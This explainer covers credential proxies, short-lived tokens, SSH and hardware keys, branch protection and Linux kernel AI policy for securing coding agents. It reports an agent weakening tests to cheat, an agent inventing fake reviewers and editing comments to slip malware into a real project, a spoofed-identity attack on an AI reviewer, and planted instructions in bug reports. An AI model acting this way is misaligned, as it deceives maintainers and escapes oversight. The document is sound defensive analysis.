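$$W = \min(t_{\text{expiry}},\, t_{\text{revoked}}) - t_{\text{stolen}}$$

If a token has no expiry date, $W$ depends on someone noticing the theft and revoking the right token, which Cline failed to do. A token that expires after an hour limits $W$ to at most an hour, even if nobody notices the theft.

### Tokens that last an hour

Maya could use GitHub's app installation tokens, which expire after one hour. She would create an app with permission to write code and open pull requests, and install it only on her login library's repository. When she starts a task, a small program that holds the app's private key would request a token from GitHub and pass it to the agent, which could then push over HTTPS.

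An app's token can also act for a person. Mistral's *GitHub repositories and permissions* explains that its GitHub app uses a user access token to commit and push for a user. The token allows only what both the user and the app are permitted to do, but the commits are attributed to the user. The app uses an installation token for its own actions. A developer who wants the agent's work to be recognisable should therefore check which kind of token a tool uses, as well as what the token permits.

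An eight-hour overnight run would need at least eight one-hour tokens, and an agent that could request a new one whenever it liked would have permanent access in practice. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, warns against keeping a refresh token beside the agent's short-lived token. Programs use refresh tokens to obtain new access tokens, so keeping one there creates "a long-lived secret by another name". Maya's issuing program should therefore stay out of the agent's reach and stop issuing tokens when the task ends or after a fixed number of hours.

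PORTICO, a system described in one of the 39 papers surveyed in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), would remove access sooner. It gives an agent a time-limited permission for each part of a task and withdraws it as soon as that part is finished. An agent that finished pushing at 10:05 would lose the permission then, even if it was set to last until 11:00.

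Expiry also causes failures. 1Password, which sells credential-management software, surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large American firms. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026), 40% of developers gave agents access that continued after the task. One network administrator blamed a major outage on an agent that was using an expired credential. The company took a long time to find the cause because it kept almost no logs for non-human accounts. After an outage like that, an administrator might understandably choose a token that never expires. Automatic renewal avoids the outage, but someone has to maintain the renewal service.

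A short token lifetime also does little to stop an agent that is following planted instructions, since a push takes seconds. The agent could send the token to someone else, who could use it for the rest of the hour unless the service accepts it only from the machine that requested it. Thakker treats how long a credential lasts and whether the agent ever holds it as separate decisions, and recommends combining short-lived credentials with a proxy.

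### Following a push through a credential proxy

Claude Code on the web, which runs Anthropic's coding agent on cloud machines, uses a credential proxy for Git. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) says that Git credentials and signing keys are never inside the sandbox with Claude.

Suppose Maya asks it to restore the missing date check. The push goes through these steps:

1. Claude commits the change on the session's branch and runs an ordinary push command.
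2. Git connects to Anthropic's proxy and identifies itself with a limited credential made for that purpose.
3. The proxy verifies the credential, then checks the repository and branch that the push would change.
4. If both are allowed, the proxy replaces the limited credential with Maya's real GitHub token and forwards the push.
5. GitHub applies the permissions of that token and the rules of the repository, as it would for any other push.

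According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, an agent can push only to the session's current branch. It can copy code, fetch updates and work with pull requests as usual, but its GitHub API requests can reach only the repositories attached to the session.

A program that took over the whole virtual machine would find the limited credential but not Maya's token, which Anthropic keeps encrypted on its own servers. But Anthropic's proxy enforces these limits, and the token behind it may have wider permissions, so Maya relies on the proxy to work correctly and on Anthropic to guard the token. Companies that run the sessions on their own machines must supply Git credentials and isolate the agent themselves.

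Teams that build their own proxy have to deal with Git encrypting an HTTPS push all the way to GitHub. An ordinary proxy can see which site Git is contacting but can't read the request or add a token to it. Anthropic describes two solutions in its security guidance. The agent can call a Git tool that runs outside the sandbox and makes the authenticated request. Or the proxy can decrypt the traffic, add the token and encrypt it again, provided the sandbox trusts the proxy's certificate. Since some programs ignore proxy settings, the team also has to block direct connections.

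### When the proxy is the confused deputy

Thakker calls a proxy that serves any request "a confused deputy waiting for instructions". If a bug report leads Maya's agent to push to another of her repositories, such a proxy will attach her token to that push.

The protection a proxy gives depends on what it checks. Docker's *Credentials* describes a proxy that runs on the developer's computer and serves agents in Docker's sandboxes. The agent sees a placeholder, and the proxy adds the real GitHub token to requests to GitHub's domains. Matching by domain keeps the token from being sent to other sites, but it doesn't distinguish between repositories. Docker suggests supplying the token that the developer's own GitHub command-line tool uses, which normally reaches all the developer's repositories. A fine-grained token for one repository would be safer.

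NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent*, a tutorial for the company's OpenShell sandbox, puts the token inside the sandbox and uses a proxy to check each request and allow pushes to only one named repository. The token is a classic GitHub token, so if the agent sent it elsewhere, the recipient could use it on every repository its owner can access.

| | Claude Code on the web | Docker's sandboxes | NVIDIA's sample policy |
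|---|---|---|---|
| Where the real token is | Anthropic's servers | The developer's computer, outside the sandbox | Inside the sandbox |
| Repositories the agent can push to | Those attached to the session | Whatever the token allows | One named repository |
| Branches it can push to | The session's current branch | Left to GitHub | Left to GitHub |

NVIDIA's policy can't limit which branch an agent can push to because it matches web addresses. Git puts the repository's name in the address of a push but sends the branch's name in the data. A proxy has to read that data to check the branch.

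A safer proxy attaches the credential to a request $q$ only if every check succeeds:

$$\text{attach}(q) = \text{valid}(c) \wedge \text{repo}(q)\in R \wedge \text{branch}(q)\in B \wedge \text{action}(q)\in A$$

Here $c$ is the agent's limited credential, and $R$, $B$ and $A$ are the permitted repositories, branches and actions. For Maya's bug fix, $R$ would contain only the login library and $B$ only a branch made for this task. $A$ would include fetching code, pushing ordinary commits and opening a pull request, but not merging or force-pushing, which overwrites a branch's history. Thakker's rules for coding agents are similar.

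The list of actions should name what the agent may do, because it is hard to foresee everything it shouldn't. Rashidi describes a study of 1,709 lists of forbidden terminal commands from GitHub, which found that between 69.0% and 98.6% of them could be evaded, depending on the type of bypass. Those lists govern commands rather than requests to a proxy, but a list of forbidden requests would also have to anticipate every harmful variation. In another study in the survey, a strict policy that checked each action in advance cut attackers' success rate from 74.6% to zero, assuming the program that enforced the policy was secure.

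People also make mistakes when writing these policies. NVIDIA's sample forbids deleting branches and changing branch protection through one of GitHub's two APIs, but permits any request for the named repository through the other. Both APIs offer those functions, so a team that copies the sample should set the same limits on each. The tutorial also has a second coding agent draft the policy and the user review it. Rashidi found that every enforcement method in the survey assumes an honest policy author and does not address errors in the policy itself.

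Even a harmless action can trigger automation with larger effects. Claude Code on the web can watch a pull request and answer reviewers' comments, and its replies appear under the user's name, labeled as written by Claude Code. In some repositories a comment can start a deployment, so Anthropic advises users to check for such automation before they turn this feature on. Anyone listing permitted actions should therefore know which workflows each one can start.

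If several agents share one credential behind a proxy, GitHub can't distinguish them, so the proxy should log which agent sent each request.

These rules don't cover what the code contains, so the agent could still push a security hole to its assigned branch, and the proxy would forward it. If the repository is public, everything in the push becomes public on arrival, so a password in a settings file would leak as it did in Apiiro's cases.

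### Lending an SSH agent to a sandbox

Developers who push over SSH can keep the private key outside the sandbox by letting programs inside it use their SSH agent, which is called agent forwarding. Docker does this automatically if an SSH agent is available on the developer's computer, and recommends it for Git over SSH and for signing commits.

Any program in the sandbox can request signatures, as in Lee's set-up, but Maya's usual SSH agent may hold more than a signing key. If she keeps keys for her employer's servers there, a malicious library could use those too. If her signing key is also registered for authentication, the library could log in to GitHub as Maya, provided the sandbox's network policy allows the connection.

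The SSH agent can't limit these logins to one repository, because the request doesn't name one. Leaving out some fixed fields, an SSH login signature has the form

$$\sigma_{\text{login}} = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}\big(\text{session} \,\|\, \text{user name} \,\|\, \text{service} \,\|\, \text{public key}\big)$$

Everyone who logs in to GitHub over SSH uses the user name "git". Git sends the repository name, the branch and the commits over the encrypted connection only after the login succeeds. An SSH agent therefore signs before any of this is sent, whereas an HTTPS proxy that decrypts a push can check all of it before attaching a token.

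Maya could solve most of the problem by running a second SSH agent that holds only a signing key, as Lee does, and sending pushes through an HTTPS proxy. Blocking outgoing SSH connections is a weaker fix when the same key is used for signing and login. If the sandbox can communicate with the outside another way, a login signature made inside it could help someone connect from elsewhere.

A sandbox may also expose keys that nobody meant to give the agent. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that commands in Claude Code's local sandbox can by default read almost the entire computer, including the folder where SSH keys are usually stored, and that they inherit any credentials in the terminal's environment variables. Yet Anthropic's 2025 announcement said that a compromised Claude Code in this sandbox "can't steal your SSH keys".

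The network limits then keep the keys on the laptop. The sandbox allows no sites at first, but an agent that pushes to GitHub needs access to GitHub, and Anthropic warns that allowing a domain as broad as github.com can let data out. Maya should explicitly block access to the key folder. On Linux, she should also install the optional component that blocks Unix sockets, including the SSH agent's. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it.

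### Keys that need a touch

Some SSH keys are kept in a small security device or a protected chip and work only when a person touches a sensor or gives a fingerprint. Like the SSH agent's confirmation prompt, this would have kept Maya's signature off the 02:14 commit. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, describes the standard that such devices follow. The device signs the request together with a counter and markers that record whether someone was present and whether the device verified who it was. For an SSH key, the signature is roughly

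$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}\big(H(\text{application}) \,\|\, \text{flags} \,\|\, \text{counter} \,\|\, H(m)\big)$$

The flags show that someone touched the device. But the device, too, receives only a fingerprint of the message, $H(m)$, and it usually has no screen. Maya can't tell from its blinking light whether she is about to sign a change that corrects the date check or one that removes it.

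A touch is even less specific for a push over SSH, because it approves a login, and a single login can deliver any number of commits to any repository and branch the account can write to.

Maya also can't tell from the light which program is asking. Ganesan points out that most desktop operating systems can't prove which process requested a signature. If her coding agent requests one just as she commits something of her own, she may touch the device and approve the agent's request by mistake.

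Asking Maya for approval more often wouldn't necessarily help. If her settings sign every commit, rebasing a branch of twenty commits takes twenty touches, and by the tenth she is unlikely to be thinking about each one. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue. Sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's own use of Claude Code, but that figure doesn't measure whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

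A touch is more informative if Maya uses the device only for her own commits and gives the agent a different way to push. She would then touch it after reading a change, and an unexpected request for a touch would be a sign that something is wrong.

### The Agent Authenticator proposal

Ganesan, an independent researcher, proposed a more ambitious arrangement in November 2026. It borrows from passkeys, the key pairs that replace passwords on many websites. A passkey works only on the site it was made for, and the browser checks the site, so a fake page can't trick a person into using it. Agents can't use passkeys directly because a person must confirm each login.

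In Ganesan's design, a separate program called the Agent Authenticator holds the agent's keys in secure hardware, with a different key for each service. The language model never has access to the keys. The runtime, which launches the agent and controls its network connections, takes the service's address from the live connection. Planted text could cause the model to request a login to an attacker's site, but the Authenticator would have no key for that site.

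Maya would first sign a mandate with her own passkey, perhaps on her phone. The mandate lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, the actions that need her approval each time, and an expiry date. She might let the agent push to one branch of her library until Friday, but require approval for publishing a release. If the agent delegates part of its work to another agent, it can pass on only part of its authority.

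For each login, the authenticator checks the mandate and signs a record that can be summarised as

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{\text{agent}}\big(\text{service},\ \text{challenge},\ H(\text{mandate}),\ \text{hardware level},\ \text{counter},\ \text{action},\ \text{flags}\big)$$

The record includes a challenge, which is a fresh value from the service that prevents anyone from reusing an old signature. It also includes a hardware level, which indicates how well the device protects the key. One flag shows that the agent is acting within its mandate, and another shows that a person approved this particular action. The service verifies the record and issues a short-lived token that can't be used without the agent's key.

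The signed data specify the action, unlike the data signed in an ordinary SSH login. If the action needs approval, Maya's phone shows a summary, and her approval covers only that request. The authenticator also keeps a chain of signed records of what it allowed and refused, including the person whose mandate applied. These records would have helped the investigator of the 02:14 commit more than a signature from Maya's key. But Maya could see which branch the agent wants to push to and still know nothing about the code.

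Ganesan checks the design against five incidents or groups of attacks from 2025 and 2026 and concludes that it would have blocked three and contained the other two. These are judgements based on published accounts, not test results. One of the three is Shai-Hulud, a worm that stole developers' tokens and used them to publish infected versions of their packages. Ganesan counts it as blocked partly because a person would have to approve each publication, which assumes that the person would refuse. The paper says that user studies are needed to find out whether people read approval prompts carefully.

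Nobody has yet built the full system. Ganesan reports no measurements of speed, ease of use or deployment, and the security analysis is informal. The next step is a version for Linux, macOS and one protected cloud environment, followed by formal proofs of the main security properties. On a laptop, the authenticator relies on ordinary software to recognise which processes it started, so an attacker with administrator access could defeat that check.

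GitHub and other services would also have to accept the new signatures. Until they do, the authenticator could fetch ordinary tokens through a broker and keep them away from the model, much as a credential proxy does today.

Developers choosing among these designs have little comparative evidence. Rashidi found in a survey that researchers test sandboxes and permission systems against attackers but almost never against each other on the same tasks. Rashidi also cites a measurement in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions in up to 17.1% of cases, and none of the permission systems in the survey was designed to prevent such actions.

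## Who should approve and merge what an agent writes?

A credential proxy can confine Maya's agent to one branch of her login library, where it can do little harm to the library's users because they install releases that her project builds from the main branch. Someone has to decide which of the agent's changes to merge into the main branch, and GitHub lets a repository's administrators set rules for that decision. BlueFlag found that many main branches have no such rules.

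### Keeping an agent off the main branch

The basic rule is that nobody pushes directly to the main branch. Every change must go through a pull request, so an agent with write access can push to its own branch but can only propose changes to main. On its own, this rule mainly guards against accidents, because whoever opened the pull request may be able to merge it immediately.

Administrators can therefore require a set number of approvals. GitHub counts only approvals from accounts with write access, and authors can't approve their own pull requests. Administrators can also list "code owners" for particular files and require an owner's approval for any change to those files. GitHub reads the list from the branch that will receive the change, so an agent can't avoid an owner's approval by removing the owner in the same pull request. GitHub's *December '25 enterprise roundup* (2025) announced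 a similar rule that requires review by a specific team.

Status checks are automated checks, such as running the project's test suite, and GitHub blocks a merge until every required one has passed. But an agent can often edit the tests as well as the code. Opus 4.6 cheated on half of Anthropic's impossible coding tasks, and weakening a test is an obvious way to cheat. Tests therefore need owners too, as do the files that list the project's dependencies and build its releases.

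Workflow files need protection even before review. GitHub can run a workflow when someone pushes to any branch, using that branch's version of the file. An agent that can edit workflow files might therefore run an altered job with the repository's secrets before anyone has opened the pull request. Withholding permission to change workflows prevents this. Administrators can also store the credentials used for publishing in a protected environment, which releases them only to jobs from chosen branches or after a named person approves.

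Rules about who can approve and merge don't work if the agent's credential can override them. GitHub's older form of branch protection exempts administrators by default. Maya administers her own library, so an agent using her SSH key could bypass her rules and push straight to main. Giving the agent a bot account with ordinary write access would prevent this.

### One change, from branch to release

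Suppose the agent restores the missing date check from a bot account, and Maya shares the project with a colleague. Under strict rules, the change would go through these steps:

| Step | Rule that applies | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pushes its work | Its credential covers one branch | The branch may contain anything |
| It opens a pull request | Main accepts changes only this way | Reviewers may trust the bot's name |
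| The tests run | A person starts the workflows, and the tests must pass | The agent may have weakened a test |
| The colleague approves | One approval, from an owner of the certificate code | The colleague may skim |
| The agent pushes a correction | New commits cancel the approval | The colleague may not read the new version |
| Maya merges | Only named people can merge | She may rely on the colleague |
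| A workflow builds the release | The publishing job waits for a named person | That person may check only the version number |
| npm receives the new version | A maintainer approves it with a second login factor | As above |

The rule about corrections is easy to overlook. For human approvals, administrators have to turn it on in the settings. Without it, the agent could add code after the colleague has finished reading.

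The last step uses npm's staged publishing, in which a new version waits for a maintainer to confirm it with two-factor authentication. If Cline had used it, the thief's token might have been enough to submit the false release but not to publish it, although npm also issues tokens that skip the second factor. Since 30 November 2026, maintainers can release several packages with one approval, according to Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes*, which reprints GitHub's announcements. The approval covers only the exact packages and versions on the screen. Approving packages together saves work for projects that publish many at once and prevents some from being released before the ones they depend on, but it also means that each approval covers more code.

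### Why requiring signatures doesn't ensure review

An administrator can require signed commits on the main branch, approvals, or both, and GitHub checks each separately. The 02:14 commit had a valid signature from Maya's key, so it would have satisfied a signature rule even though nobody had read it. A newcomer's unsigned fix would fail that rule even if two maintainers had reviewed it carefully.

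GitHub signs the commits of its own Copilot cloud agent but still requires a person to review the pull request.

The agent's signature may not reach main. If Maya combines the agent's commits into one through GitHub's website, GitHub's signature replaces the agent's.

### What GitHub's own agent may not do

Copilot cloud agent can't approve or merge a pull request. GitHub also doesn't let it mark its own draft as ready for review or run Git's push command directly. Only people with write access can give it work, and it never receives comments from anyone else. GitHub removes hidden text, such as comments that don't show on the web page, before passing an issue to the agent. If a maintainer assigns it a stranger's bug report, it presumably still receives the visible text, which could contain planted instructions.

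By default, a person with write access must also review Copilot's changes and click a button before any workflow runs on them. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* advises reviewers to be especially alert to changes in workflow files. The delay is a nuisance when a developer only wants to know whether the tests pass, so in March GitHub added a setting that lets administrators remove the approval requirement. The announcement, *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026), warns that workflows may have access to secrets.

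The person who assigned the task can't supply the required approval. GitHub's summary of the agent's risks says that this person can't approve the pull request, but the review guide says more precisely that their approval "won't count toward the required number", so someone else has to approve. The same rule applies to scheduled runs, which GitHub attributes to whoever set them up.

Not counting the requester's approval keeps two people involved, but only in repositories that require approvals. Elsewhere, the person who asked for a change can mark it ready and merge it alone. The restriction also depends on GitHub having a record of who asked. If Maya's agent works from a bot account she created herself, GitHub treats the two accounts as unrelated, and her approval of the bot's pull request counts. The records would show an author and a separate reviewer, although Maya had both requested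 and approved the change.

### When Copilot approves

On 1 September 2026, GitHub began letting Copilot's AI reviewer submit approvals that count toward the number a pull request requires, which Copilot's coding agent can't do (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The feature is in public preview and is off by default. Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request looks ready to approve, but it doesn't count as an approval unless an administrator has turned approvals on.

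Administrators at three levels control whether Copilot can approve changes. Enterprise administrators can forbid it everywhere or let each organisation choose. Organisation administrators can turn it on or off for all their repositories, enable it only for chosen ones, or let repository administrators decide. Repository administrators can also choose which file paths Copilot may approve. If someone pushes new commits after Copilot approves, its approval lapses.

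A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot cloud agent, for organisations that enable a particular licensing policy. The September announcement doesn't exclude those pull requests from approval. If GitHub counts Copilot's approval on them, a developer could assign a task to Copilot, have Copilot approve the result and then merge it, even in a repository whose rules seem to require a second person. Administrators can prevent this by keeping Copilot's approvals off or by also requiring review from a named team of people.

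The value of such an approval depends on what the reviewer misses. In its post of 30 November, GitHub published figures for three levels of review. The cheapest found 57% of the real issues. The most thorough, Max, which GitHub advertises as able to approve pull requests, found 67%. About 73% of Max's findings were real. A Max review cost $7.90 and took 12 minutes at the median.

Max combines eight AI reviewers, on the reasoning that only one of them has to notice a bug. If each has probability $p$ of finding it and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ reviewers does is

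$$1-(1-p)^n$$

In GitHub's example, each reviewer has a 60% chance of finding a bug ($p$ = 0.6), so the chance that at least one finds it is 84% with two reviewers, 94% with three and above 99.9% with eight. Max's 67% is far lower, presumably because models tend to miss the same bugs and the model that combines their findings discards some. GitHub acknowledges that some bugs remain hard for a given model however many times it runs, and that repeating the same reviewer helps less after the third run. Mixing models from OpenAI and Anthropic, at a cost of $3 per pull request, raised the share of critical bugs found on GitHub's benchmark from 61.3% to 66.2%.

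Even 67% may be too high, because GitHub estimates the number of real issues from those that people and other AI reviewers noticed, which leaves out any bug that everyone missed. The figure also describes mostly unintentional mistakes. Someone who wants to plant a flaw can test it against an AI reviewer in a private copy and submit it only once the reviewer misses it.

### Agent Merge

GitHub has also introduced Agent Merge. According to GitHub's guide to the Copilot desktop app, once a user turns it on for a pull request, Copilot reads the request, fixes whatever is blocking it and merges it "as soon as GitHub allows". Agent Merge keeps working in the background, even after the app restarts, and turns itself off after the merge.

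The version on GitHub's website repairs failed workflows and merge conflicts but, unlike the app version, can't respond to reviewers' comments. It completes the merge through auto-merge, an older feature that merges a pull request once it meets every requirement. A repository administrator has to allow auto-merge. The guide mentions no administrator setting for Agent Merge itself, which is available in the app on all Copilot plans.

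Agent Merge doesn't override branch protection, so whether a person reviews the final code depends on how well the administrators wrote the rules. If main requires a colleague's approval and new commits cancel it, Copilot can fix a failed test, but the colleague has to approve the code again. If old approvals stay valid, Copilot could change the code after the review and merge its own changes. If the repository requires only passing tests, no one has to read the code before it merges.

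### The reviewer that trusted famous names

SC Media's *AI code reviewer fooled by spoofed developer identity* describes an April 2026 test by the security company Manifold Security. Manifold's team set the author name and email address on a malicious commit to those of a trusted developer, which Git allows anyone to do. A workflow passed the change to a reviewer based on Claude, and the reviewer relied on the false identity and approved it.

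Manifold had configured the workflow to approve changes from "recognized industry legends" automatically. Claude was therefore applying a bad rule, and the test doesn't show how often it would approve the same code if asked to judge the code alone. Still, a busy maintainer might write such a rule to speed up routine updates from known contributors. Manifold argues that a person might have questioned an unusual change, whereas the same false name can fool a model every time.

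The workflow could have exposed this forgery by checking either which GitHub account opened the pull request or whether the commit had a valid signature from the developer's key. But a thief can take over a well-known developer's account, and the developer may have a coding agent that reads strangers' bug reports. A rule that skips review for trusted people also skips it for anyone or anything using their credentials.

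### A maintainer who refused

People can be deceived about identity too. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that an agent had tried to deceive a real maintainer in this way. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

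In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project unrelated to the exercise. It researched the maintainers, opened a pull request and created several false identities to press one maintainer to accept it. WorkOS's *An agent invented a reviewer to get its pull request merged* (2026), drawing on AISI's technical report, adds that the agent presented the change as a bug fix. One of its invented users claimed to have the bug and to have read the code and found nothing harmful, and the agent's main account thanked this user for the "independent verification". When a real outsider pointed out the malware, the agent edited its earlier comments to look innocent and described the code as an honest mistake.

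The maintainer refused the change. AISI found no harm from any of the 19 actions, but warned that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

The conditions were unusual because AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the permitted scope, although agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. AISI doesn't yet know when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Its figures imply that 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included unsanctioned actions, but most of the actions were part of one sustained effort, so that rate is a poor guide to how often agents would take such actions in ordinary work.

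The case is encouraging but thin evidence for human review, because it is only one refusal and the maintainer had help. A member of the public suspected the code and opened it in an isolated environment. GitHub's rules also helped. According to WorkOS, GitHub holds automated checks on a first-time contributor's pull request until a maintainer allows them, and nobody did, so the project's workflows never ran the malicious code. Administrators can now remove much the same hold for Copilot.

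On GitHub, an invented user has no write access, so its approval doesn't count towards a required total. WorkOS, which sells software that detects fake accounts, therefore goes too far for GitHub when it concludes that a two-approval rule amounts to a one-approval rule if a convincing second user is easy to invent. But the agent only needed its fake users to persuade someone who could approve its code, and in a small project that is often one person. *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that security specialists were also concerned about approvals that depend on one person's judgement. If two approvals had been required, the agent would have had to fool a second maintainer as well.

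### How much can people review?

The maintainer in AISI's case was reviewing a suspicious change from an unknown account, with a stranger's warning beside it. A developer reviewing an agent's eighth pull request of the morning has less reason to be careful. GitHub justifies its AI reviewer by arguing that people "can't read every line of that growing volume". GitHub has a financial interest in this claim, since it profits from both the agents that write the code and the reviewers that check it. But it has also had to let maintainers limit how many pull requests they receive from people without write access, according to its list of recent announcements.

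GitHub's review figures show that serious warnings often don't lead to a fix. GitHub classes a comment as critical if it describes a concrete problem that someone should fix before merging. Developers fixed 59.9% of the critical problems that the cheapest review level reported, and 76.3% of those that Max reported, which leaves about 24% to 40% unfixed. These figures don't measure carelessness, because some of the comments were false alarms, and another AI system decided both how serious each problem was and whether anyone had fixed it.

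A reviewer can also read every line of a change and still miss malicious code. securityv0 (2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus, working as a coding assistant, added one line to a project's dependency list, and a developer merged it. The package brought in malicious code that the diff didn't show. This is a single account from a little-known site, but the mechanism is familiar, since installing a package also installs its dependencies. Copilot cloud agent checks new dependencies against GitHub's database of known malware before it finishes a pull request. A required status check could do the same for every agent's pull requests, though it would miss malicious packages that nobody had reported yet.

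None of these sources measures how often reviewers approve harmful changes from agents. A useful experiment would put known flaws into a realistic stream of agents' pull requests and count how many flaws passed review as the number of pull requests per day rose.

### Matching the approver to the change

People can't give every change the same attention, so it makes sense to focus on the files where a mistake would do the most damage. With GitHub's path settings, a team could let Copilot approve corrections to plain text and require a person to approve changes to login code, tests, dependencies and workflows.

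In the attempt that Microsoft observed, the bot hid its malicious code in a documentation page, so documentation may be a riskier place to start letting Copilot approve changes than it seems. If visitors' browsers run what is on a page, a person should review it like any other code. Someone also has to be responsible for the settings that control which paths Copilot may approve, and no agent's credential should be able to change them.

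If Maya works alone and requires one approval, her own doesn't count when she uses Copilot cloud agent, and she has no colleague to ask. She could let Copilot's reviewer approve the change, but that would satisfy the rule without anyone having read the code. It would be more honest to require a pull request and passing tests, set the number of approvals to zero, and treat Copilot's review as a second opinion. She would read each change herself before merging and confirm each release with her second factor. Her agent could then make only as many changes a night as she is willing to read in the morning.

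## What rules have software projects and organisations set?

If Maya works alone, she can decide how far to trust her agent, but the maintainers of a project with thousands of contributors have to write down their limits and hope that strangers follow them. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have argued about their rules in public for more than a year and have already dropped one.

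### What a kernel contributor certifies

The Linux kernel documentation's policy on AI tools, *AI Coding Assistants*, bars AI agents from adding Signed-off-by lines because "only humans can legally certify" the Developer Certificate of Origin. The person who submits the code must review all of it, make sure its licence is compatible with the kernel's, add the sign-off and take full responsibility. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, merged the policy on 10 February 2026, according to the *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/coding-assistants.rst*, and it came out with Linux 7.0.

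The certificate is a short statement about where code came from. By signing off, a contributor certifies one of three things:

- they wrote at least part of the code and have the right to submit it under the project's licence
- they based it on earlier work whose open-source licence allows them to pass it on
- they received it from someone who certified one of these things, and haven't changed it.

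The contributor also accepts that the project will keep a public record of the contribution, including the sign-off, indefinitely.

A coding agent can type the line, but the line is a promise, and someone has to answer for it if it is false. An AI agent has no legal personhood, as Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung point out in *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards and laws, so any authority it has comes from a person or an organisation. An agent may also lack the relevant facts. It probably has no information on whether Maya's employment contract gives her employer the rights to code she writes at weekends.

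A person who signs off on generated code has a similar problem, since it is hard to tell whether a model has reproduced someone else's code from its training data. The policy makes the submitter bear the risk without removing that uncertainty.

### Why a developer can obey the policy and still lend out a key

The kernel's policy covers the sign-off, which is a line of text, and the responsibility that goes with it. It doesn't mention SSH keys or commit signatures. Under its procedure for finding and fixing bugs, the assistant should commit a working fix with a detailed message and no sign-off. On a laptop like Maya's, where Git signs every commit automatically, an agent that followed this procedure exactly would attach the developer's cryptographic signature to code that nobody had read yet.

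The policy is stricter about what an assistant may send. In the last step of the same procedure, the assistant gives its results to the person reporting the bug and "must never send anything itself". Most kernel contributors can't push to the project's repositories and instead email their changes, called patches, to maintainers. The ban on sending is therefore the kernel's nearest equivalent to withholding commit rights. But it appears only in the instructions for bugs, and it isn't clear whether it also covers an agent writing a new feature.

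### The rise and fall of "Assisted-by"

The first version of the policy also asked contributors who used AI to disclose it by adding an "Assisted-by" line that named the agent and the model, according to the Linux 7.1 copy of the kernel documentation.

In 2025, Sasha Levin, a kernel maintainer who works at Nvidia, submitted a patch for Linux 6.15 without disclosing that a language model had written all of it, according to a Tom's Hardware article reposted by SoylentNews. The code worked but made the kernel slower, and neither review nor testing caught this. Torvalds admitted that the patch hadn't been properly reviewed, partly because it wasn't labelled as AI-written. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that Levin pushed for a written policy at that year's Maintainers Summit and promised to draft one, but didn't commit to enforcing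 it.

In July 2026 the kernel developer Christian Brauner proposed shortening the line to "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model). He argued that naming specific models "provides free advertising to proprietary software companies" and adds little or no useful information. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* passed the change on for comment but was nervous about setting policy without a consensus. He noted that at least one maintainer deleted the lines before accepting patches. The developer Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested recording what the model was used for, such as design, code or tests, because this would tell a reviewer more than the model's name.

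A later copy of the Linux kernel documentation contains Brauner's short form, which leaves out the model's name. If a model turned out to keep making the same mistake, its name would have helped maintainers find other commits to check, at least where contributors had filled in the line honestly.

Jeff Layton of Red Hat wanted to remove the line altogether. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, objected in the thread *Re: [PATCH] Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* that the line was already useful for many patches in his areas. By October he supported removing it, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules*.

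Low compliance seems to be why the Linux kernel dropped its requirement that developers disclose AI use. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026), drawing on LWN's reporting, says that 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in the Linux 7.3 cycle, about 10%, carried the disclosure line. One maintainer guessed that roughly 90% of contributors now use language models. Because that guess counts people rather than changes, comparing the two figures doesn't show how many lines were missing, but nobody at the summit on 8 October thought compliance was good. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others kept quiet for fear of a backlash. The summit agreed to drop the requirement, and the current policy has no section on it.

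### What is left of disclosure

Kernel maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch. Participants at the summit suggested explaining this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* asks contributors to be open about the origin of their work and to understand all of it.

A cover letter isn't part of the commit, so anyone who investigates a bug years later will have to look for it in the mailing list's archive. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, complains that people will no longer be able to easily tell whether a language model introduced a defect. The complaint is fair, but the old line wouldn't have helped much, because so many contributors left it out that its absence never showed that a person had written the code.

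LPAR also warns that unlabelled AI code could make the kernel's licence unenforceable in the United States, where purely machine-generated work gets no copyright. The Copyright Office guidance that LPAR quotes doesn't go that far, because people can still claim protection for their own contributions to a mixed work. But they are expected to identify those contributions, which is harder without a record of which code was AI-generated.

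Laurent Pinchart, another kernel developer, didn't want to drop the requirement without replacing it. As Linux Stans reports, he argued that a rule makes the project's expectations clear, which has value even if some people cheat. The kernel project has always had such people and has always rejected their work. Torvalds replied with a parody, writing that if tools are evidence of incompetence, Pinchart should give up compilers and write in low-level assembler. He said the kernel project would not forbid tools, but "I expect people to understand what they are doing".

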